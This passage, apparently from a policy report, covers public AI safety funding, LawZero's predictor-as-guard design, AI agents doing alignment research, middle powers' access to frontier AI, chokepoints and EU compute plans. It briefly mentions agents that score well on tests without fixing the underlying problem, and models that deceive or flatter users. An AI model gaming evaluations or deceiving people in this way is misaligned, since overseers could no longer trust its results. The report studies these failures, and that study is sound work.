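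The Alignment Project addresses that worry more directly, though its researchers have had less than a year to work. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable, so that developers could steer it towards safer results.

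It is unclear how much more money will follow. In February the UK AI Security Institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A one-off round is a poor way to build a field, because researchers deciding whether to move into alignment need to know that there will be money after the first grant.

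ARIA's programme has changed more. Its researchers work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or hardware meets its specification. The original plan was to build the tools, build specialised AI systems that could use them, and show that AI could then run things like energy grids or supply chains with measurable guarantees of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency dropped the specialised systems and turned the demonstrations towards cybersecurity because AI advanced faster than it had projected. That progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A tightly controlled way of using such AI is less useful when people can get the AI without those controls.

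One early project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can write proofs for widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Such proofs could help any country facing AI-assisted cyberattacks, whoever builds the leading models. But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, so people still have to get the specification right.

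ARIA was right to change course, but it had to abandon much of its design for a multi-year programme because of what companies did in the meantime. The same could happen to any public funder in this field.

### LawZero

LawZero is a Montreal non-profit founded in June 2025 by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, and its backers included the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). Philanthropists therefore kept the organisation running while governments decided whether to fund it.

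In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Seven months later they committed funding to LawZero. News reports put the sum at C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes it as "up to" that amount. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies. C$300 million would last about ten years at LawZero's initial rate of spending, but larger-scale computing will use it up much faster.

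Most leading AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals. LawZero wants to build a system called Scientist AI that only makes predictions. An ordinary language model learns to imitate text that mixes facts, opinions and lies. LawZero instead gives the model information about each statement's source and reliability. The model should then learn how likely a claim is to be true, rather than how likely somebody is to write it.

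An organisation could use this predictor as a guard for someone else's agent. Before each action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold. A low threshold would let less harm through but stop a lot of harmless work.

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the safety of this design, introduced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The predictor learns to approximate a "Bayesian posterior", the probability one should assign to a claim given the evidence. According to the summary on Yoshua Bengio's website, such a system can predict agents' actions and their consequences without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal.

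The argument applies to a system trained in this particular way. Researchers still have to show that a very large neural network comes close enough to that description, and that it can recognise harm in the plans of an agent that may be more capable than it is. A user could also turn a safe predictor into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

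LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure, but it now depends heavily on the Canadian and German governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the project as a way of "strengthening Canada's sovereign AI capacity". In the invented example, two countries would not have paid for research that benefited everyone equally. Canada and Germany presumably expect something extra for themselves, such as jobs, expertise and computing. That is a good reason to pay, but the rest of the world will gain most if LawZero publishes its methods and American and Chinese companies adopt them.

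LawZero gives safety researchers somewhere to work at scale outside the leading companies, but it still relies on the American supply chain. Nvidia donated computing resources to it in July, according to LawZero (2026).

### Would more money help?

The Alignment Project could probably have supported more good work with a larger fund. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that received nothing must have failed on quality, but it seems unlikely that all of them did. Sceptics can argue that the field is short of good people and ideas, and that extra money would go to weak projects. The large number of rejections at the first stage is consistent with this, since the institute judged applications partly on feasibility and the ability of the team.

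Canada's experience suggests that the time needed to find researchers, review proposals and sign contracts also limits spending on AI safety. CIFAR awarded less than a tenth of its C$27 million in the first year, and a larger budget would not have made the process faster. Such delays are a serious drawback if AI that can automate AI research is only a few years away.

A more uncomfortable objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into popular products. The Stanford team in the Alignment Project will test whether its method can also speed up training and improve performance. Work on monitoring or on finding dangerous behaviour seems less likely to have this effect, so a funder could favour it. Keeping risky findings secret is harder to justify, because the case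 for public funding depends on sharing findings.

Companies can also ignore outside research, particularly if it would slow them down or drive customers away. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have all supported the Alignment Project, so they seem to expect something useful from it, but a donation does not commit them to using the results. This is the most serious objection for a country without a leading developer. It should prefer research that is useful even if the companies ignore it, such as ARIA's proofs for common software or the Vector Institute's comparison of models. For other research, it needs a way to get developers to adopt the findings, through cooperation or rules.

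### Should funders buy compute or human judgement?

Public programmes mostly pay people to do research, and AI has begun to do some of that research. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

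This worked on failures that people had already defined and could measure, so the agents could try many methods and keep those that scored well. Small models may also respond differently from the leading ones. Still, for problems that can be defined and measured in this way, a grant that pays only a researcher's salary now looks poorly designed. The Alignment Project already offers its researchers cloud computing and credits for using AI models, and other funders should probably do the same.

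AI has been much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing, which averages 50 per cent, would reach 60 per cent on 92 pairs about one time in 25. Since this was the best of several models, its score is weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and found that two scored near chance and one below it.

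Funders should therefore keep paying people to choose projects, although the human figure is only 77 per cent and good proposals will sometimes lose. They should also pay experienced researchers to turn vague worries about AI into tests that agents can work on. Agents may find ways to score well without fixing the underlying problem, so the same researchers would need time to check the results.

This division of labour is fairly promising for a middle power. Its researchers can write and publish tests without access to unreleased models, and can run experiments on open-weight models. But the best research agents will probably come from American companies, and a country that builds its safety programme around these agents could lose access to them in another cut-off like the one in June.

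## What can a country gain without building its own frontier models?

A country can buy access to frontier models from abroad and spend its own money on using them well. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue for this in *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). They say middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier models to their governments and economies, although they were never going to win the race to build the best ones. They warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives".

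Leicht has also co-written a report on how the United States could export more AI to its allies, so his advice suits American sellers. It could suit buyers too if they can rely on the supply and keep enough of the gains.

### Buying without getting trapped

The simplest danger is that a supplier raises its prices or quietly offers a weaker product, as software companies sometimes do. A buyer that can switch suppliers is fairly safe from this. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht therefore wants governments to avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer, and to build software that works with any model.

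A shortage of computing power is harder to deal with, because running AI takes a lot of it, countries can't stockpile the results, and an exporter that runs short may serve its own customers first. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, and so does having some domestic compute.

The exporter's government may also cut off a country's access altogether. Leicht thinks fully insuring against this would cost too much, because an economy that ran entirely on its own models and chips would be very inefficient in peacetime. He suggests running national security systems in secure domestic data centres. As a fallback, he would also keep a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier at lower cost. France's Mistral could play this role for several European allies.

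Having several suppliers under one government protects a country against high prices, but much less against that government restricting access. When Anthropic's best models went offline in the June cut-off, a customer with several American suppliers could turn to OpenAI, but two weeks later OpenAI limited its own new release at the US government's request.

Leicht worries most that ministers will mistake a domestic fallback for a future frontier developer and force everyone to use it. He complains that French civil servants begin meetings by struggling with an official alternative to Zoom before giving up and making a phone call. Firms forced to use second-rate AI would suffer more than these civil servants do. But a fallback also needs customers to survive. A government could require it only for systems that must keep working through a cut-off, where a somewhat weaker model that is always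 available may well be better.

### Putting the models to use

Access to AI models changes little by itself. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag fraud. Models can already compare declarations and find oddities, but officials still have to justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to help with that. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling in the records and a quarter with patients.

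*AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that labour markets, public finances and social readiness will matter as much as frontier models in deciding which economies gain. This is encouraging for middle powers, because governments can change these on their own.

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Leicht argued that governments that fear mass layoffs should not make it harder to fire people, advice that goes against most politicians' instincts. He said such rules would keep workers in tasks that AI does better, while foreign competitors moved theirs into tasks where people still have an advantage. Domestic firms would then lose business and eventually lay people off anyway. In his illustration, a country holds unemployment at 5 per cent for a year or two and then faces 15 per cent.

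In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht prefers the Danish system, in which firms can dismiss workers fairly easily and the state pays generous temporary benefits and retrains people. Young workers may need something else, since a 23-year-old programmer who wants a career would gain little from a guarantee of today's wage. Leicht suggests subsidising junior jobs so that young workers learn skills that stay useful alongside AI. He admits he has no good answer if AI takes over service jobs altogether. Retraining would then not lead to jobs, and a government might do better to simply pay people.

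### A tax base that rests on wages

AI could shrink the tax revenue that pays for benefits and retraining. OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, raise on average about half their tax revenue from labour and another 30 per cent from consumption, according to the economics column *Free Exchange*. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that these taxes may bring in less just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

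Ieong, Saputra and colleagues explain in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that higher productivity may not bring in the extra revenue governments tend to expect, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than capital.

Suppose a firm employs someone at a total cost of €50,000, of which the state collects €20,000 in income tax and social contributions. The firm replaces this worker with a foreign AI service that costs €10,000. The firm's profit rises by €40,000, and at a corporate tax rate of 25 per cent the state collects €10,000, half as much as before. The state may also have to support the worker. Most of the tax on the AI company's profit probably goes to another country.

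The proposed remedies differ mainly in what they would tax:

- **Consumption.** Brookings' *Future tax policy* recommends relying more on consumption taxes and opposes taxes on robots or compute, which would discourage investment. A country can tax what its residents buy wherever the AI company is based. But these taxes weigh most on poorer households, and people who lose their jobs buy less.
- **Company profits.** Leicht prefers corporate income tax to a tax on AI use, according to Reed's *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), because a tax on use would discourage adoption. Data centres help, since a company cannot move them to a tax haven. He still expects a massive revenue crisis.
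- **Very high profits worldwide.** Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies, building on the OECD's global minimum tax. The United States has already won its multinationals an exemption from much of that minimum tax, so it seems unlikely to accept a tougher one.

A finance ministry could at least estimate how much tax revenue it would lose if, for example, a tenth of wage income became profit, and how much of that profit would arise abroad.

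### How far behind are the alternatives?

The case for importing frontier AI is strongest if the best models are much more useful than free open-weight ones. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The gap in scores was eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag has widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months.

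The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so a government should test models on its own private tasks before choosing one.

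The leading open models have also made sudden jumps. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The next day, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third on an independent index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published. The estimates from different months are therefore too noisy to show a clear trend, but a lag of four to eight months seems a fair summary for 2026.

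### What are those months worth?

Frontier models offer little advantage over open models for routine office work. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. But investors have their own bets to promote, and the other 5 per cent could be worth more than all the rest. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare a popular Chinese model at $1.15 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25, about 22 times as much. Many customers paid the higher price, so the better model must have been worth a lot to them for some tasks.

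Frontier access gives the largest advantage where AI systems compete against each other. A bank's trading system has to beat other banks' systems, and a hospital's cyber defences have to beat the attacker's tools, so no fixed level of quality is good enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Criminals can run a model like this without safeguards. Open models are about six months behind the frontier in cyber, so a hospital with frontier access has roughly that long to repair its weaknesses before attackers have comparable open models, while a hospital without access has no head start. Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give defenders this kind of head start.

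Leicht thinks a lead of a few months in AI could come to matter across the whole economy. At present, if AI discovers a new material in America a few months early, American firms gain little advantage, because making a product from it may take two years anyway. With automated factories, a firm could test each idea sooner, feed the results back into the model and patent the next improvement before its rivals had started. AI companies already use their best models to build better ones, and they can stop competitors from using those models in the same way.

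The size of this effect depends on how fast the leader grows. If two economies follow the same path, one of them four months behind, and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the leader is only 1 per cent richer at any moment. At 30 per cent a year it is 9 per cent richer, and if output doubles every year it is 26 per cent richer. These gaps stay constant as long as the lag stays at four months, so a small lead compounds only if the lag lengthens.

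Leicht expects the gap between the leading companies and their followers to widen, because the leaders have more compute and followers will find it harder to copy models they cannot see or use. The measurements so far are consistent with a slow widening but do not show the runaway lead he fears. They also cover only released models, and the leading companies use stronger ones internally. For now, a country can reasonably run most of its public services on cheaper models, pay for the best ones in cyber defence and research, and watch the gap closely.

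### Who earns the money?

A country that imports AI could still earn much of the profit from using it. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes the optimistic argument that AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expert know-how, trusted brands and supplier relationships, and that competition between AI companies may leave most of that value to the owners of these other inputs. He adds that most of those owners are outside the United States. If he is right, much of the gain from American AI will go to people in other countries.

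Garicano and Saa-Requejo give evidence for the first step. Businesses can switch between language models fairly easily, and cheap open models limit what the leading companies can charge. Those companies also have to spend their revenue on the next model to stay ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, about $559 million, or 5 per cent of revenue. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that one quarter is weak evidence about the long run. The argument would fail if one company pulled far ahead or a few stopped competing on price.

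A country may lose what it gains from its factories if American investors buy them while the owners still undervalue them. Leicht cites Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus as an example and wants governments to screen such purchases. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic loss for the UK. But a founder who cannot sell to the highest bidder may start the next company elsewhere, so screening makes most sense for a few firms that would be very hard to replace.

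Factories also have to be ready for AI. In Leicht's example, a model suggests a better way to make a robot part, skilled workers adjust the production line, and sensors measure whether the change worked. A plant with few sensors and strict limits on sharing its data could not do this, and an American company might find it easier to build a new plant in the United States.

China is a serious competitor in robotics and industrial AI. It accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The paper therefore advises middle powers to avoid competing on price and to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers may refuse a Chinese control system at any price. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots and industry, but it would still depend on a US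 supplier because it plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

### Who holds the chokepoints?

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform and others cannot quickly replace. Several of AI's chokepoints are outside the United States. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that no amount of American investment could quickly reproduce what allies supply.

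| Step | Main holders | Weakness as a bargaining tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with parts from Germany's Zeiss | American rules reach some foreign equipment made with American technology |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan relies on American support against China |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | One of the three makers is American |
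| Wafers and specialised chemicals | Japan above all, with suppliers in Europe and South Korea | Customers can replace some of them within a few years |
| Processing critical minerals | China | Australia and Canada have large reserves but process much less |

Cutting off memory chips would probably disrupt AI chip production sooner than cutting off ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because every new leading AI chip needs memory and supplies are already tight. ASML gets the most attention because it is the only company that makes these machines, but if it stopped shipping them, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had, at least until they needed spare parts.

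Countries without such a company may still have something the United States wants. Leicht describes AI as a multiplier, so if it doubles what a factory can produce, an ally with many factories becomes twice as useful in a contest with China. Germany, Japan and South Korea could offer this manufacturing capacity, though making the offer attractive would take years of investment.

### Hosting data centres in return for access

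A country without a chokepoint can offer to host data centres. In a compute-for-access deal, it provides land, electricity and quick permits so that an American AI company can get more computing power. In return, the company promises to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the deal. For example, the United States raised food standards during talks on its technology agreement with Britain, and the agreement stalled. A company that has spent billions on a foreign data centre would also have a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. As of June 2026, Leicht knew of no deal that guaranteed the host access on the same terms as in the United States.

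Companies most want to build data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life. A one-year delay costs an American project about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its value. Doubling its electricity price costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. The model relies mostly on public data, so the order of these costs is more reliable than the exact amounts.

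By their estimates, a large project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Leicht thinks a host would have to deliver a much larger centre, of about one gigawatt, within one to two years. Most of these countries are too slow for that. The Emirates' figure also does not account for the war with Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026.

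Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits and grid connections for projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades, and advise against subsidies. India instead offers a twenty-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a single 100-megawatt data centre. That seems a poor bargain for a government that may soon need to replace revenue from taxes on wages.

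A country that hosts a data centre can tax and inspect it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that hosts with even a small share of the world's compute could do real damage by taking it offline. But companies will avoid a country that seems likely to do so. Hosting a data centre also does not give a country control of the models, which need regular updates from their developer.

Such a deal would not have allowed Anthropic to disobey the order behind the June cut-off, though it might have helped the host to get an early exemption. Leicht says that the cut-off did not break the principle of equal access, because Anthropic switched its models off for Americans too. But the order covered only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities in time, the order would have produced the inequality these deals are meant to prevent.

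### Bargaining with Washington

Davidson's plan for middle powers starts from the idea that the United States needs them to stay ahead of China. In its first stage, they keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI advances, and they insist on the same commercial access as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. (The second stage would build limits into the most powerful AI systems themselves.)

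Some of his methods are ordinary commerce and diplomacy. Middle powers would host data centres, use so much American AI that cutting them off would hurt the sellers, buy large stakes in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also take more drastic steps, preparing a credible alternative in China and, if the United States refused them access, threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

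The threat to turn to China would certainly get attention, since China lacks advanced chips and equipment. Davidson admits that it is far outside what politicians would now consider. It is also hard to believe, because Taiwan would be strengthening a government that claims its territory, and Japan, South Korea and much of Europe depend on American military protection. Even preparing to turn to China could limit a country's access to American AI, since Leicht expects the United States to check foreign firms for ties to China before letting them use its most sensitive models. Running Chinese open-weight models for routine work is a much safer way to show that a country has other options.

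The United States aims to organise its suppliers through Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and AI models that had 24 signatories by September 2026. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU followed in late June after initial opposition from France. Brookings sees benefits in the initiative, including protection against Chinese pressure.

But early membership did not exempt Japan or South Korea from the June order. Joining may also limit which other initiatives a country can join. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, although a joint European and Asian project might also fit the description. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

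Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. A country can *specialise* in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has, but it has to guess which part will matter in the 2030s. It can *align* with one superpower, as the Emirates did in return for American chips and data centres, but it suffers if that superpower changes its policy. It can *share* costs and bargaining with others, as EU members do, if they can agree. Or it can *hedge* by mixing suppliers, as Japan and Singapore do, which takes skilled staff and may strain relations with all sides.

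In practice, countries combine these strategies. Japan hedges between suppliers, specialises in chip materials and has joined Pax Silica. For a small country that controls no supply chokepoint and has few engineers, the only feasible choice may be to align with one superpower and keep open-weight models as a backup.

### What happened when states withheld supplies

In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied imposing a ban. Japan released the captain within weeks, but historians disagree about whether the halt in shipments was the reason. Japan then helped finance an Australian producer, and over the next decade Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

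Japan itself tried something similar in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. It tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. It still granted licences, so the factories kept running, and South Korea did not give way. South Korean firms soon replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but found the light-sensitive coatings harder to replace. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president offered a compromise on compensation.

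The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has not changed its policies in return, and it still makes only a small fraction of the AI chips that American companies do. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely because the United States asked it to. By the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had a prototype of such a machine, but it had not produced working chips.

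China got faster results in 2025 by restricting exports. In April it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within about two months carmakers in several countries had paused production. By July the United States had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and reversed its decision to block Nvidia's H20 chip. The American commerce secretary linked the H20 reversal to the talks on magnets. After China announced much wider controls in October, the two countries agreed to suspend some of their restrictions for a year.

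That autumn, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order over the company in November.

Withholding supplies worked quickly in these cases when factories ran out of a cheap part within weeks. Substitutes took years, so the side that withheld supplies had time to bargain, but it also pushed its customers to look elsewhere. Its gains were usually limited or temporary. None of these cases involved a middle power withholding something from the United States, and the clearest successes were China's, which does not rely on its targets for defence.

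### Retaliation and rebuilding

If the Netherlands or South Korea did use its supplies as leverage, the United States could respond outside AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, less intelligence sharing and less help for European security, including in Ukraine. Brookings adds tighter licences for AI chips and new conditions in cloud contracts. Leicht admits that no AI policy can fix the weak bargaining position of a country that needs American protection. A stockpile of chips, and software that can move between suppliers, would give a country some time, and a group of countries would be harder to punish than one. Brookings thinks middle powers should avoid using their supplies to apply pressure at all, and rely on the fact that both sides would lose from a break.

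The United States could also rebuild the missing capacity at home. It already has one of the three memory makers and some advanced chip factories. Experience with lithography suggests that the hardest steps take more than a few years to copy. But better AI could speed this up, and an open threat would give Washington a reason to start. Leicht accepts that no chokepoint is permanent and advises countries to negotiate early, because their terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. But an early promise is less useful if the United States can later break it without consequences, so a country has to keep its chokepoint valuable after signing.

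Given these limits, allies would do better to make modest demands than to seek a promise of permanent access to every frontier model, which would be hard to obtain and even harder to enforce. They could ask for 90 days' notice before any cut-off that affects their hospitals, power grids and banks, with an exception for emergencies. The United States would give up little by agreeing, and a hospital would have time to move to its backup model before losing the one it relies on.

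## What would a CERN for AI do?

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries own and pay for together. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, when many of their best physicists were leaving for the United States and no single European country could match American research. It now has 25 members. Its staff build and run particle accelerators for thousands of visiting physicists, who discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN.

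People who want a "CERN for AI" usually hope to copy four of CERN's features. A treaty binds the members, so a new government cannot easily abandon the project. The members share the cost according to the size of their economies, which gives CERN a stable budget for machines that take a decade or more to build. Scientists, rather than ministers or companies, choose the experiments. Most of the equipment is in one place.

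### One name, three projects

Some proposals mainly aim to give scientists computing power, since few universities can afford enough chips to study large models. This is the closest to CERN's everyday work of running expensive machines for visiting scientists. Unlike a particle collider, though, the chips could be split among ten countries with little loss, unless the countries wanted to train one very large model.

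Other people want a laboratory for trustworthy AI, whose researchers would work out how to make advanced systems reliable. Some supporters think it should not build AI systems of its own, according to Chatham House. It would then need access to companies' models.

The most ambitious version is a public developer of large models, able to compete with American and Chinese companies. It would need far more money than the others, and much of its work would be too valuable or too dangerous to give away. A minister who supports a "CERN for AI" could therefore mean a computing service, a research institute or a rival to OpenAI.

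### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed plan combines a research institute with a model developer. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would study trustworthy general-purpose AI from the start and could one day build some of the world's most advanced models. It would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The upper figure is almost €12 billion a year, roughly eight times CERN's annual budget but a little over 1 per cent of what the world now invests in AI each year. AI chips last about four years on average, so the members would have to start replacing them soon after the first budget ran out.

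The research side follows the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. If the plan passed this review, the director would get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire people, award grants and choose partners. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of about one programme in ten, provided the successes were important enough. They would reserve at least a quarter of the staff and computing budget for basic research, such as working out what happens inside a neural network, because funding tends to go to work that produces quick results.

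ARPA-style directors mostly fund teams at universities and companies, but this would not suit sensitive work or the training of large models. The institution would do that work with its own teams, often in secure buildings. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), the think tank's first report on the idea, proposed a single hub for researchers and one to five separate data centres.

A board of political representatives, one from each member state, would decide strategy and appoint an executive director to run the institution. CERN gives each member state one vote and two delegates, one of whom represents the country's scientists. Petropoulos and colleagues want only political representatives on the board because they think governments would otherwise seek influence through unofficial channels. Two panels of outside experts would advise the board, one on the institution's mission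 and the other on which models to scale up and release.

Votes would depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The plan does not specify the voting weights. For example, if 30 countries shared half the votes equally and half in proportion to what they pay, a country that pays a quarter of the budget would get 14 per cent of the votes, and one that pays 0.2 per cent would get almost 2 per cent. Small countries would have less influence than at CERN, but the largest contributors would probably not pay otherwise.

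The founders would be EU countries, their close partners such as Norway, and the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, paying less and taking part only in less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

Members would benefit from jobs at partner laboratories and data centres in more than one country. Companies could license the models, and the institution could rent out spare computing power. The Centre for Future Generations prefers a legal form called an EU "joint undertaking", which would let members share any profits if the board agreed.

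### What the EU has done

Commission President von der Leyen endorsed a CERN-like approach in 2024 and said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of "a CERN of AI". Four EU programmes now cover parts of that idea. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, runs the two largest.

| Programme | Money | AI chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
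| AI Factories | €2.6 billion | About 32,000 in EuroHPC's supercomputers in 2024; the German machine JUPITER has since added about 24,000 | 19 sites in 16 countries, with 13 smaller "antennas" |
| AI gigafactories | €1 billion from the EU, which member states must at least match; €4 billion more planned | None yet; at least 600,000 if all seven sites go ahead | Bids due on 3 December |
| RAISE, a network for AI in science | €107 million for the pilot | None of its own | Pilot launched in November 2025 |
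| Frontier AI initiative | Mainly computing time | Uses EuroHPC's machines | Competition to train a large open model |

The AI Factories are support centres attached to public supercomputers. They offer start-ups and small firms free computing time and advice, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. This helps companies adapt existing models, but the EU capped computing spending at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 leading chips when Petropoulos and colleagues wrote. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects existing research groups and funds scientists who use or study AI.

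The gigafactories are much larger. The EU wants four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute. Europe's share of the world's compute may still not rise, because the worldwide total is growing so fast.

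The headline budget is €30 billion, of which €20 billion should come from private investors. Of the public share, the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Most of the roughly €20 billion that the EU is often credited with putting into public AI computing is therefore only planned.

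Companies will finance, build and run the sites. The EU and its member states promise in advance to buy computing time, which helps the companies borrow. If a site's computing equipment costs €3 billion, the EU can commit to buying up to €510 million of computing time, and member states must at least match that commitment. The operator has to find customers for the rest. These may include the large American cloud companies, whose services at the site may not have to meet its sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out the irony that the project is supposed to reduce these companies' dominance.

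Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October EuroHPC moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. The lack of bids was little evidence of weak interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts rarely submit early. By mid-November Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies had formed a consortium to bid. Spain and Portugal had pledged €200 million for the first phase but had still not agreed on their joint project in late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

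### Is any of this a CERN?

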